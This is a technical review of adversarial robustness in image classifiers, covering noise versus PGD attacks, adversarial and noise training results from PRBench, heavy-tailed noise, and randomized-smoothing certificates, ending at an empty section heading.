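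The disagreement is about what a developer should do. Ford and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a defence also report its accuracy on noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, because they regard robustness to corruption and robustness to attacks as nearly the same problem. Sutton and colleagues conclude that adding noise in testing or training is an inefficient way to find or remove adversarial examples. The formula supports Ford and colleagues' recommendation mainly when noise errors are common enough to measure. At a standard deviation of 0.1, an adversarial distance of 0.5 gives 3 errors in 10 million draws, and a distance of 1 gives about 1 in $10^{23}$. A test with a few thousand draws would find no errors at either distance, so it could not tell them apart. Raising the standard deviation to 0.4 gives measurably different error rates of 11% and 0.6%, but for the formula to hold,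 the boundary must then stay flat out to a norm of about 22, and clipping becomes important.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, tried to rule out poor data as an explanation for adversarial examples. They generated 66 million small pictures of curves and trained a ResNet-34 to tell whether a curve crosses itself, which a program can determine exactly. The network was right on 98.75% of new pictures. PGD with an L2 norm of 0.15, an RMS change of less than one brightness step, cut this to 12.86%, so the decision boundary was still close to most pictures.

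They also let the attacker change the parameters of the curve instead of the pixels, so every attacked picture was one the generator could have produced. Accuracy under the most effective version of this attack was 94.8%, and the remaining errors were mostly on curves that people also find hard. The damaging attacks therefore produce pictures outside the set that the network was trained to classify. Gaussian noise does too, which fits the view of Ford and colleagues that errors on noisy pictures are a better guide to attacks than errors on clean ones. However, PGD lowered accuracy far more than Gaussian noise of the same norm.

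### Vision-language models and robots

Recent measurements on larger models show the same gap. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs*, Banerjee and Saifuddin (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures. They used about 77,000 questions, some about single objects and others about relations, such as whether a biscuit is to the left of a banana. PGD ran for ten steps with a budget of 4/255. The Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 2/255 and was clipped at 4/255.

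| Model and type of question | Clean | Gaussian noise | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, objects | 85.7% | 85.8% | 70.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5, relations | 57.3% | 57.3% | 35.9% |
| Gemma-4, objects | 68.1% | 68.2% | 60.0% |
| Gemma-4, relations | 53.3% | 53.0% | 37.7% |

In three versions of LLaVA trained to resist attacks, noise lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. PGD lowered it by up to 9 points in one version and by at most 2.4 in the other two. PGD was set up to push the picture's internal features away from their original values, not to cause wrong answers, so an attack on the answers themselves might do more damage.

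Banerjee and Saifuddin's noise is too weak to be evidence, as they take it to be, that the weakness on relations is specific to attacks and not a general sensitivity to corrupted pictures. It has an RMS of about two brightness steps, whereas the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has a standard deviation of about 20 steps. The comparison does show that a random change within the attacker's budget is nearly harmless. It is still unknown whether realistic noise also impairs the classification of relations more than that of objects.

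However, larger models can still fail under noise. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) tests three vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera pictures and written instructions. Two of them withstood Gaussian noise on the pictures, but the third's performance collapsed. The paper also applies PGD to the pictures. It treats failures under PGD as a sign that the model depends on small visual margins, but does not assume that the same perturbation would work in the physical world.

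### Heavy-tailed noise beside attacks

None of these experiments used heavy-tailed noise. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) came closest, testing a vision-language-action model with several kinds of noise and with adversarial patches, which are small areas that the attacker may repaint freely. The robot failed in 48% of trials under Gaussian noise, 83% under speckle noise, 85% under salt-and-pepper noise, and 100% with a patch on its arm.

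The paper suggests that sharp, local changes in brightness disrupt the model more than smoothly distributed noise. That may be true, but as with the comparison in *HOLE*, the failure rates can't establish it unless the kinds of noise were equally strong after clipping. They also don't isolate the effect of the tails, because speckle in its usual form produces few extreme pixels but did almost as much harm as salt-and-pepper noise.

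*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) provides older evidence that the distribution of independent pixel noise matters for a real network. It describes a generator trained to produce the most harmful noise it could while drawing each pixel independently. The median L2 norm at which noise changed the label was smaller for the learned noise than for Gaussian or uniform noise. Independent noise with mean zero and equal variance should do equal harm if the boundary is flat and no weights dominate, so at least one of these conditions failed.

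No published experiment seems to test the same classifier with both adversarial attacks and Cauchy, other alpha-stable or Student-t noise. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. The tester could match Gaussian and Cauchy noise by their RMS change after clipping, apply both to the same pictures, and measure each picture's adversarial distance in the L2 and L1 norms. The L1 distance is important because an L1 attack can concentrate its change on a few pixels, as Cauchy noise does by chance. If Cauchy noise did more harm than Gaussian noise mainly to pictures with a small L1 distance, that would suggest that a few influential pixels explain the difference.

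## Whether training for one kind of robustness gives the other

Developers can prepare a network for random noise by adding noise to its training pictures. To prepare it for attacks, they can use adversarial training, in which an attack such as PGD alters each training picture and the network learns the correct label for the result. In PRBench, the largest comparison of the two approaches, Zhang and colleagues trained 229 models on seven datasets, using ten network designs and 13 training methods. The table gives some of their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. In training, neither the noise nor the attacks changed any pixel value by more than 8/255. The last three columns give results for noise at a level of 0.12, using only pictures that the network classified correctly without noise.

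| Training | Clean pictures | AutoAttack | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 47.1% | 30.6% | 29.8% |
| On uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 70.5% | 49.3% | 48.1% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.8% | 46.3% | 94.9% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Training on noise helped against noise but not against attacks, while training on attacks helped against both. On these figures, training on attacks helped more against noise than training on noise did.

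### What the noise level means

For uniform noise, a level of $\gamma$ means that each value changes by a random amount between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$. According to its appendix, PRBench confines the Gaussian and Laplace noise to the same range. The results suggest that it does this by drawing noise with scale $\gamma$ and moving every value beyond $\pm\gamma$ back to the limit. If so, the RMS change is $0.718\gamma$ for Gaussian noise and $0.727\gamma$ for Laplace noise, compared with $0.577\gamma$ for uniform noise. Gaussian noise at level 0.08 would then be almost exactly as strong as uniform noise at level 0.10, and Laplace noise at level 0.08 would be very slightly stronger.

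The measured robustness fits this closely. With ordinary training, it was 61.9% under Gaussian noise at level 0.08, 61.7% under uniform noise at 0.10 and 61.0% under Laplace noise at 0.08. For the network trained on uniform noise, the corresponding figures were 82.5%, 82.3% and 81.9%.

The Gaussian and Laplace columns are nearly the same because the limit makes the two kinds of noise almost equally strong. This agreement is good evidence that trained networks respond to independent noise of finite variance mainly according to its RMS, as the formula for a flat boundary predicts. But the limit also removes the tails of both distributions. If this reconstruction is right, 32% of the Gaussian values and 37% of the Laplace values end up exactly at the limit. PRBench therefore can't show how well either kind of training prepares a network for rare, extreme pixels.

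### Why the benefit runs mostly one way

A linear classifier shows where the asymmetry comes from. Let $\ell(m)$ be the training loss for a picture with margin $m$. An attack that may change every value by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, so adversarial training minimises

$$\ell\big(m - \varepsilon\|w\|_1\big).$$

Noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ raises the margin as often as it lowers it. For weak noise, the average loss is approximately

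$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\Big(m + \sum_i w_i\delta_i\Big)\Big] \approx \ell(m) + \frac{s^2\|w\|_2^2}{2}\,\ell''(m).$$

The last term acts as a mild penalty on large weights. Yuan and colleagues cite several studies from the 1990s that derived such penalties for neural networks, and one that disputed whether the equivalence is exact.

Suppose a linear CIFAR-10 classifier has 3,072 weights of absolute size 1. An attack with a budget of 8/255 lowers its margin by 96, while uniform noise within the same budget typically changes the margin by about 1. A margin of 2.3 keeps errors under this noise to 1%, so noise training provides little reason to move the boundary farther away once the classifier reaches that margin. An attack could still cross it by changing every input value by a fifth of a brightness step. To withstand the 8/255 attack, adversarial training has to produce a margin above 96, and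 noise would then need to be about 40 times as strong to cause errors in 1% of draws.

PRBench's training noise was weak, with an RMS of about 0.018 in the uniform case. Sutton and colleagues trained on large noise and found that it reduced accuracy while hardly reducing the share of pictures they could attack. The flat-boundary formula suggests why. A typical attack in their CIFAR-10 experiments had an L2 norm of about 1. For a boundary at that distance to cause errors in 1% of draws, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of 0.43, which is more than the harshest level in ImageNet-C. Noise hides much of the picture before it is strong enough for the network to learn anything about the nearest attack.

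Adversarial training does not always improve robustness to noise either. Ford and colleagues' MNIST network trained on attacks did much worse than an ordinary one under strong Gaussian noise. In PRBench, however, the MNIST network trained on PGD did better than the ordinary one, keeping the correct label in 97.8% of draws under uniform noise of up to 0.45, compared with 83.5%.

The limit on the noise could explain the difference. Ford and colleagues' network seems to resist attacks by thresholding pixel values. If a network's threshold is about 0.5, noise of at most 0.45 never pushes a black or white pixel across it. But the Gaussian noise in Ford and colleagues' test, with a standard deviation of 0.3, would push about 5% of those pixels across. Cauchy noise would push some across even at a much smaller scale. PRBench's finding that adversarial training also protects against noise may therefore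 not extend to heavy-tailed noise.

### What adversarial training costs

The most obvious drawback is a drop in accuracy on clean pictures, which was 11 percentage points in the CIFAR-10 example. The noise results above don't show this drop because they leave out pictures that were misclassified before any noise was added. The next table counts those pictures as failures.

| Training | Uniform noise, level 0.03 | Uniform, 0.08 | Uniform, 0.12 | Laplace, 0.12 |
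|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 28.3% |
| On uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 45.3% |
| On Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% | 64.8% |
| On PGD attacks | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 76.5% |

By this measure, training on Gaussian noise was better than adversarial training under weak and moderate noise, about equal under uniform noise at level 0.12, and clearly worse only under the strongest noise. A developer who expects mild sensor noise and no attackers would do better with the network trained on Gaussian noise.

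The benchmark's choice of test levels also favours adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues tested noise at nearly four times the level they had used in training. On MNIST, where they trained at 0.3 and tested at no more than 0.45, the advantage disappeared. At the highest level, the networks trained on uniform noise and on PGD both kept 97.8% of their correct answers. Adversarial training's advantage on CIFAR-10 may therefore come partly from extrapolating better to noise stronger than any used in training. A fairer comparison would include networks trained on noise as strong as the test noise.

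The advantage also varies with the dataset. On ImageNet-50, a set of 224 by 224 pixel photographs in 50 classes, a ResNet-18 with ordinary training labelled 69.9% of all pictures correctly under uniform noise at level 0.12, compared with 58.8% for one trained on PGD. Independent noise cancels out better over so many pixels, so there was less room to improve on ordinary training. On CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 pictures with shrunken ImageNet photographs, the corresponding figures were 1.1% for ordinary training, 44.0% for training on Gaussian noise and 60.8% for training on PGD.

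Adversarial training also tends to produce networks whose robustness drops more between training pictures and new ones. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD was 25 percentage points less accurate on test pictures than on training pictures. Under uniform noise at level 0.03, PRBench reports a gap of 11.4 points for this network, 6.2 for ordinary training and 4.8 for training on uniform noise.

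The PGD-trained network's robustness to noise was 99.6% on test pictures, so a gap of 11.4 points would put its robustness on training pictures at 111%. The gaps under noise therefore make sense only if they count as failures the pictures that were misclassified before noise was added. In that case, they mostly reflect the drop in ordinary accuracy between training and test pictures. They are evidence that adversarial training overfits, but not that its protection against noise fails on new pictures.

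Zhang and colleagues support the comparison with an upper bound on the gap. For adversarial training, the bound contains an extra term that does not vanish as the number of training pictures grows. The term arises because a small change in the network's weights can change which perturbation is worst, and this can make the gradient of the loss jump. An average over noise changes more smoothly. However, the extra term remains even when the attack budget is zero and adversarial training is the same as ordinary training, so the bound is too loose to show that the real gap is larger.

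Computing time is another cost. One pass through the training pictures took 3 seconds with uniform noise and 30 seconds with PGD.

From these results, Zhang and colleagues "cautiously" propose what they call a bold hypothesis, that there may be little practical need for separate methods of training for noise. They do not consider such methods obsolete, note that the hypothesis rests on their current evaluation setting, and hope others will test it. Their caution is justified, because the results support adversarial training where both attacks and strong noise are a concern but don't show that it is the best preparation for noise alone.

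Some variants of adversarial training reduce clean accuracy less. KL-PGD, which Zhang and colleagues introduced, searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's predicted probabilities, instead of the one that most increases the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, it had a clean accuracy of 87.6%, an accuracy of 44.8% under AutoAttack and a robustness of 94.7% under uniform noise at level 0.12. Compared with PGD training, its accuracy was 3.7 points higher on clean pictures and 1.6 points lower under AutoAttack.

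### Training against most perturbations

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* makes the case for a compromise. A few very rare perturbations may force a network to give up a lot of accuracy, so it could be better to protect against most perturbations and ignore the rest. The method minimises the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst fraction $\rho$ of random draws:

$$\inf_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha + \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}\big[\max(\ell(x+\delta)-\alpha,\,0)\big]\right\}.$$

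The threshold $\alpha$ separates the draws with high loss from the rest. When $\rho = 1$, the method is ordinary noise training, and as $\rho$ approaches zero it approaches training on the worst perturbation.

In PRBench, a network trained with this compromise on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 89.9% and a robustness of 68.3% under uniform noise at level 0.12. Plain training on uniform noise gave higher values for both and took a twentieth of the time. The compromise seemed to help against a 20-step PGD attack, where the network's accuracy was 33.5%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was zero.

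Zhang and colleagues used only 20 draws per picture, which helps to explain the failure under attack. If the boundary is flat, the worst of 20 draws typically moves the picture only about 1.9 standard deviations towards it, far less than an attack can. With so few draws, no choice of $\rho$ brings the method close to adversarial training. The method did better on MNIST, where the network kept 98.5% of its correct answers under the strongest uniform noise, slightly more than with any of the adversarial methods. However, this network also had no resistance to AutoAttack.

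Another method, AT-PR, trains on adversarial examples chosen to improve robustness to noise. It runs PGD from several starting points and picks the example that lies deepest inside a region of errors, on the assumption that removing large regions reduces the failure rate most. On CIFAR-10 it reached 86.4% on clean images, 44.0% under AutoAttack and 95.5% under uniform noise at level 0.12. This is a better balance than PGD training achieved, but each pass took 160 seconds.

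*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, from September 2026, reports further gains against noise. For each training picture, the method starts from random pixels and takes noisy gradient steps towards a picture that is close to the original and likely to be misclassified. It then trains on the result, giving slightly less weight to pictures with a high loss. At a noise level of 0.2, a ResNet-18 trained this way kept 80.6% of its correct answers on CIFAR-10, compared with 77.0% after PGD training. On CIFAR-100, a larger network kept 67.1%, compared with 59.0% after PGD training and 66.5% after MART, an existing form of adversarial training. At level 0.1, the differences from PGD training were much smaller. Under PGD attack, however, the ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 32.5%, compared with 45.8% after PGD training.

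The theory behind the method points in a different direction from the method itself. If a classifier gets a picture wrong, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least $\ln 2$. Since the loss is never negative, Markov's inequality gives

$$P_{\text{fail}} \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\nu}[\ell(x+\delta)]}{\ln 2}.$$

The lower bound on robustness in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* is a version of this inequality that uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Apart from constants, the method aims to maximise the negative of the expected loss under Gaussian noise. This is the same as ordinary training on Gaussian noise, which is not among the eight baselines in the main comparison.

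Unlike the theory, the practical version makes the weights nearly equal. With the suggested setting, each picture's weight is proportional to $e^{-0.001\,\ell}$, so a difference of 5 in the loss changes the weight by only half a per cent. Removing the weights lowered robustness at level 0.2 from 67.1% to 64.0% for the larger CIFAR-100 network, but made no difference for the ResNet-18. The three-point drop seems more likely to come from variation between training runs than from such a small change in the weights.

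The gains more plausibly come from the choice of training perturbations. Even with the weights removed, the method beat PGD training at this noise level in three of four comparisons and did slightly worse in the fourth. The method penalises the squared L2 distance between the perturbed picture and the original, and when the decision boundary is flat, the failure rate under independent noise depends on the picture's L2 distance to it.

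### From one kind of noise to another

In an early test of transfer between kinds of noise, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) trained networks on distorted pictures in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*. The networks outperformed people on the distortion they were trained on but did very poorly on others. For example, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not make a network robust to uniform noise, or vice versa.

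Later work found that the strength of the training noise matters. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* reported in 2020 that training with Gaussian noise of carefully tuned strength improved accuracy on many corruptions absent from training. It noted that Geirhos and colleagues had used much stronger noise.

PRBench's results support the same conclusion for noise without heavy tails. The robustness of the network trained on uniform noise differed by less than one point between uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise of nearly equal RMS. At level 0.12, its robustness falls from 70.5% under uniform noise to 48.1% under Laplace noise, but the Laplace noise is stronger at that level.

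Yuan and colleagues tested whether robustness transfers to and from heavy-tailed noise. For CIFAR-10, they trained a ResNet-20 on the original images plus ten copies with alpha-stable noise, and repeated each experiment five times. They also trained a network on a mixture of noisy copies with six values of $\alpha$ between 0.9 and 2. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C.

| Training | Average of all corruptions | Impulse noise | Glass blur | Defocus blur |
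|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 60.5% | 49.1% | 33.4% | 66.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 65.3% | 63.0% | 58.3% | 64.7% |
| Six values of α | 68.5% | 74.2% | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| Cauchy noise | 68.9% | 75.6% | 66.6% | 69.4% |

Training on Gaussian noise gave partial protection against impulse noise. Training on Cauchy noise gave much more, which is expected because clipped Cauchy noise turns scattered pixels black or white, much as impulse noise does. Robustness to blur also improved, which is more surprising because blur looks nothing like the training noise.

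Yuan and colleagues tried a range of noise scales for every $\alpha$ and kept the best one. This makes the comparison fairer than using one scale for all, which would have made the Cauchy noise much stronger. Their range for CIFAR-10 also seems wide enough. If the values are SciPy scales, the RMS change on mid-grey pixels after clipping ran from 0.03 to 0.36 for Gaussian noise and from 0.11 to 0.37 for Cauchy noise, so the search included Gaussian noise nearly as strong as the strongest Cauchy noise.

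A bigger concern is how they chose the best scale, since they describe no separate validation pictures. If they chose the scales by accuracy on the test pictures, their results are somewhat too optimistic, and testing on CIFAR-10-C does not fully remove the problem because it consists of corrupted versions of the same photographs. Most of their own noisy test sets also used heavy-tailed noise, so a Gaussian scale that did well on those may have been too strong for other corruptions. The defocus blur results are some evidence of this, since the network did slightly worse on blurred pictures after Gaussian training than after training on clean pictures.

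Tuning the scale of each noise separately is the right way to find out which noise produces the best network in practice, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the tails, because the chosen noises may differ in strength as well as shape. To isolate it, Yuan and colleagues would have had to compare networks trained on Gaussian and Cauchy noise with the same RMS change after clipping, preferably at several strengths.

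They did not test their networks against adversarial attacks. Clipped Cauchy noise, like Gaussian noise, largely cancels out across pixels, so the argument about linear classifiers gives no reason to expect that training on clipped Cauchy noise would protect much against such attacks.

The advantage of Cauchy noise over Gaussian noise was also much smaller on MNIST-C, a set of corrupted handwritten digits. Average accuracy was 45.6% after Gaussian training, 46.3% after Cauchy training and 51.5% after training on a mixture of the six values of $\alpha$. The mixture used about 18% more training pictures than the others, which may have helped a little. Still, it was the best on MNIST-C and within half a percentage point of the best on CIFAR-10-C, so it is a safer choice than Cauchy noise alone for a developer who doesn't know what noise to expect.

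## Using noise to guarantee robustness against attacks

A low failure rate under random noise gives little assurance that a classifier will withstand an attack, but we can use it to prove that a different classifier built from it will withstand small changes to a picture. Randomized smoothing builds this second classifier by adding noise to the picture many times, running the original classifier (the base classifier) on each noisy copy, and returning the most frequent label. If one label wins by a large enough majority, no attacker can alter the result with a sufficiently small change to the picture.

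With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, a base classifier $g$ and a list $Z$ of $d$ independent standard Gaussian values, the vote is

$$G(x) = \arg\max_k \Pr\big[\,g(x+\sigma Z) = k\,\big].$$

Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first guarantee for such votes with tools from differential privacy, and Li, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, proved a stronger one. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then found the best possible one. If the winning label has probability at least $p > \frac12$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

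$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the vote.

### Deriving the radius

Let $A$ be the set of pictures to which the base classifier gives the winning label. A noisy copy of $x$ lands in $A$ with probability at least $p$. An attacker adds $\delta$, which moves the centre of the noise to $x+\delta$, and succeeds only if the probability of landing in $A$ falls to one half or less. The shape of $A$ is unknown, so the proof uses the shape that helps the attacker most.

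At any point $z$, the density of the noise around $x+\delta$ divided by the density around $x$ is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x) - \|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio increases in the direction of $\delta$. The attacker therefore gains most if $A$ contains only the points where the ratio is lowest. These are all the points on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. Any other set with the same probability around $x$ keeps at least as much probability after the move.

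For the flat boundary to leave probability $p$ on the near side, it must lie at a distance of $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$. The attack brings the centre of the noise closer to it by $\|\delta\|_2$, so the winning label keeps a probability of at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

This is above one half as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

The radius equals the earlier estimate of the adversarial distance for a flat boundary, and Ford and colleagues used the same Gaussian geometry. That estimate assumed the network's boundary was flat, whereas here a flat boundary is the worst case. Cohen and colleagues also show that $p$ alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because a base classifier with the same $p$ and a flat boundary would fail just beyond it.

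The base classifier can be any function, so the theorem still applies if the noisy pictures are clipped, because clipping counts as the classifier's first step. However, the noise must have the same distribution around the attacked picture as around the original, so the theorem doesn't cover noise that depends on the picture, such as photon noise.

### How large the radius is in practice

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in two steps. They use 100 draws to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh draws to find a lower confidence bound on its probability. They accept a 0.1% chance that the bound is too high.

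If all 100,000 draws agree, the bound is $0.001^{1/100{,}000}$, or about 0.99993. The radius is then 3.8 standard deviations, or 0.95 for $\sigma = 0.25$. This is the largest radius the test can certify at that noise level, even for a base classifier that is never wrong. The next table shows how slowly the radius grows with the number of draws.

| Lower bound on p | Radius divided by σ | Radius for σ = 0.25 | Draws needed if all agree |
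|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.58 | 688 |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 0.77 | 6,905 |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 0.93 | 69,075 |
| 0.99999 | 4.26 | 1.07 | 690,773 |

An L2 radius also gives an L-infinity guarantee. In an image with $d$ values, a change of $a$ to every value has an L2 norm of $a\sqrt d$. A radius of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 therefore covers every L-infinity change up to $0.95/\sqrt{3072}$, or about 4/255, which is half the usual attack budget of 8/255. On a 224 by 224 picture, the same radius covers less than one brightness step.

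A larger $\sigma$ gives a larger radius for the same $p$, but it also makes the noisy copies harder to classify, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on noisy pictures. Their ImageNet results from 2019 show the trade-off in certified accuracy, which is the share of test pictures for which the vote is correct and the guaranteed radius is at least a chosen size.

| L2 radius | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Best σ |
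|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

### The guarantee is for the vote

The theorem's guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the base classifier that labels each copy. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is wrong on a clean picture and on everything within an L2 distance of 1 from it, but right everywhere else. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 puts a typical noisy copy at a distance of about 14, so practically none of the copies land in the faulty region, and all 100,000 draws would give the correct label. The vote would then be safe against any change with an L2 norm below 0.95, even though the base classifier gets the clean picture wrong without any attack.

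The guarantee therefore holds only if the deployed classifier uses the vote. Li and colleagues stress that their method adds noise at test time, unlike an earlier proposal to improve adversarial robustness by training classifiers to handle Gaussian noise. Other researchers found that earlier proposal ineffective.

Voting makes each prediction slower. On the hardware that Cohen and colleagues used, certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Predicting without certifying a radius took 0.15 seconds with 100 draws, but the system abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. With 10,000 draws it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention, since a perturbation just inside the radius may bring the vote close enough to a tie to trigger it.

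### Which noise suits which attack

The best noise depends on the norm that limits the attacker. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) studies this dependence through the noise's level sets, the surfaces on which its density is constant. An attack shifts the whole noise distribution, and the vote is safest if the shifted distribution still overlaps heavily with the original. The best level sets are cubes for L1 attacks and spheres for L2 attacks. For L-infinity attacks the best shape is a complicated polytope, but spheres are a good substitute in high dimensions.

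The L1 case has a short derivation. Take independent noise whose density is symmetric with a single peak of height $h$. Shifting the noise on one value by $\delta_i$ changes the probability of any outcome by at most $h|\delta_i|$, and these changes at most add up across values. The winning label therefore keeps a majority as long as

$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p-\frac12}{h}.$$

Uniform noise between $-c$ and $c$ has a peak density of $1/(2c)$, which gives a radius of $2c(p-\frac12)$. No other distribution with the same variance has a lower peak.

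Uniform noise is better than Gaussian noise against L1 attacks mainly when the vote is fairly close. If both have an RMS of 0.1 and $p$ is 0.6, the L1 radius is 0.035 for uniform noise and 0.025 for Gaussian noise. At $p = 0.99$, Gaussian noise gives the larger radius, 0.23 compared with 0.17 for uniform noise.

In experiments, uniform noise gave clearly higher certified accuracy against L1 attacks than Gaussian or Laplace noise. Yang and colleagues attribute much of this to training, since their convolutional networks learned to classify pictures with uniform noise more accurately than pictures with the other two. A fully connected network, whose structure does not reflect which pixels are neighbours, showed no such difference in accuracy. The suitability of a noise distribution therefore depends on how accurately a network can learn to classify pictures with that noise, as well as on the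 radius formula.

### Heavy tails and generalised Gaussians

Yang and colleagues also tested heavy-tailed noise against L1 attacks, using independent Pareto noise and a power-law distribution with cubic level sets. After tuning, the power law matched uniform noise, while the Pareto noise did worse. Against L2 attacks, a power law with spherical level sets matched Gaussian noise. They conclude that the shape of the level sets matters more than the tails.

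Yang and colleagues compared distributions at equal variance, so they could not include Cauchy noise, which has no finite variance. The L1 derivation above still covers independent Cauchy noise, whose density peaks at $1/(\pi c)$, and gives a radius of $\pi c(p-\frac12)$. This simple bound understates the true radius when $p$ is close to 1. On mid-grey pixels, Cauchy noise of scale 0.016 causes the same RMS change after clipping as Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. With $p = 0.6$, it guarantees an L1 radius of about 0.005, a fifth of the Gaussian figure. Much of the RMS change from Cauchy noise comes from a few large changes, while most values move very little, so it hides an attacker's small change less well.

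*Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) argues that Gaussian noise is not the best choice even for L2 attacks, because in high dimensions nearly all of it lies in a thin shell far from the picture. The paper proposes modifying the Gaussian so that its density has an infinite peak at the centre. In calculations by Yang and colleagues, however, such a peak only reduced the certified radius.

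Shu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing*, studied noise with a density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|z\|_2^\eta}{2s^\eta}\right),$$

where $s$ is a scale and $\eta = 2$ gives the Gaussian. At equal RMS, the certified radius hardly changed with $\eta$. The reason is that the norm of the noise is almost constant in high dimensions. With $\eta = 0.5$ the noise is heavy-tailed by definition, yet on CIFAR-10 its norm typically varies by only 2.6%. A classifier would almost never see the tail.

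A second family, which multiplies such a density by a power of the norm, did help in a method called double sampling. This method also measures how often the correct label comes up under another noise distribution, which rules out some of the worst-case base classifiers and so can justify a larger radius. The new noise raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 6.4% over the original version of double sampling.

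### The limit for L-infinity attacks

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves that guarantees against L-infinity attacks need more noise as the number of values $d$ in the image grows. An attacker who may change every value by $\varepsilon$ can shift the image by an L2 distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ in many perpendicular directions. For the guarantee to hold for every base classifier, the noise must be wide enough to hide a shift of that length in each of these directions, so its standard deviation must grow like $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ for at least 99% of the values.

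No choice of distribution avoids this growth. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) similarly finds that Gaussian noise has essentially the best dependence on $d$ of any independent noise. Uniform noise is worse because its width has to grow in proportion to $d$.

An attack that changes each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image an L2 distance of up to 1.74, and a 224 by 224 image up to 12.2. To guarantee robustness at these distances, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of at least 0.46 on CIFAR-10 and 3.2 on the larger image, even if the classifier gives all 100,000 noisy copies the same label. After clipping, the stronger noise would turn almost nine in ten mid-grey pixels black or white.

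Independent noise has to be strong to give such a guarantee, but it doesn't have to be heavy-tailed in the usual sense, although Blum and colleagues also say it must be. Their theorem requires large values to be likely enough at one particular size, not at all sizes. Their appendix shows that Gaussian noise, which has thin tails, meets this requirement if its standard deviation grows like $\sqrt d$.

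They conclude that the noise will eventually obscure the useful information in the picture, but that depends on what the extra pixels contain. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures from 32 to 48 and 64 pixels a side and raised the noise in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24, certified accuracy was similar at all three sizes. An enlarged picture repeats the same information, so a network can average neighbouring pixels to remove the additional noise. Cohen and colleagues make the same point about high-resolution photographs, which stay recognisable under stronger noise than small ones. The limit is most serious when a label depends on fine detail that averaging would destroy.

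The limit also assumes that the certificate uses only the label probabilities under one kind of noise. In theory, double sampling can overcome the limit if the base classifier is always right on noisy copies within a certain distance of the picture. Shu and colleagues note that real classifiers may not satisfy this condition well.

### Does the vote need exponentially many draws?

Sutton and colleagues argue that using random noise to certify robustness is inefficient in high dimensions. Their theorem shows that the number of draws needed to find even one error can grow exponentially with $d$. This is a sound objection to using noise to search for attacks on the base classifier, but not to using it to certify the vote, which doesn't require finding any errors. The more the draws agree, the larger the certified radius. If all the draws agree, 301 are enough to certify a radius of $2\sigma$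 with a failure probability of 0.1%, whether the picture has 3,072 values or 150,528.

Their theorem also keeps the total norm of the noise fixed, whereas in smoothing it grows with $\sqrt d$. For a certified radius of $2\sigma$, the norm of the noise is about 28 times the radius on CIFAR-10 and 194 times on a 224 by 224 image. The difficulty in high dimensions is therefore training a base classifier that stays accurate under such noise, rather than the number of draws. In the ImageNet results, accuracy without an attack falls from 67% to 44% as the noise gets stronger.

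### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

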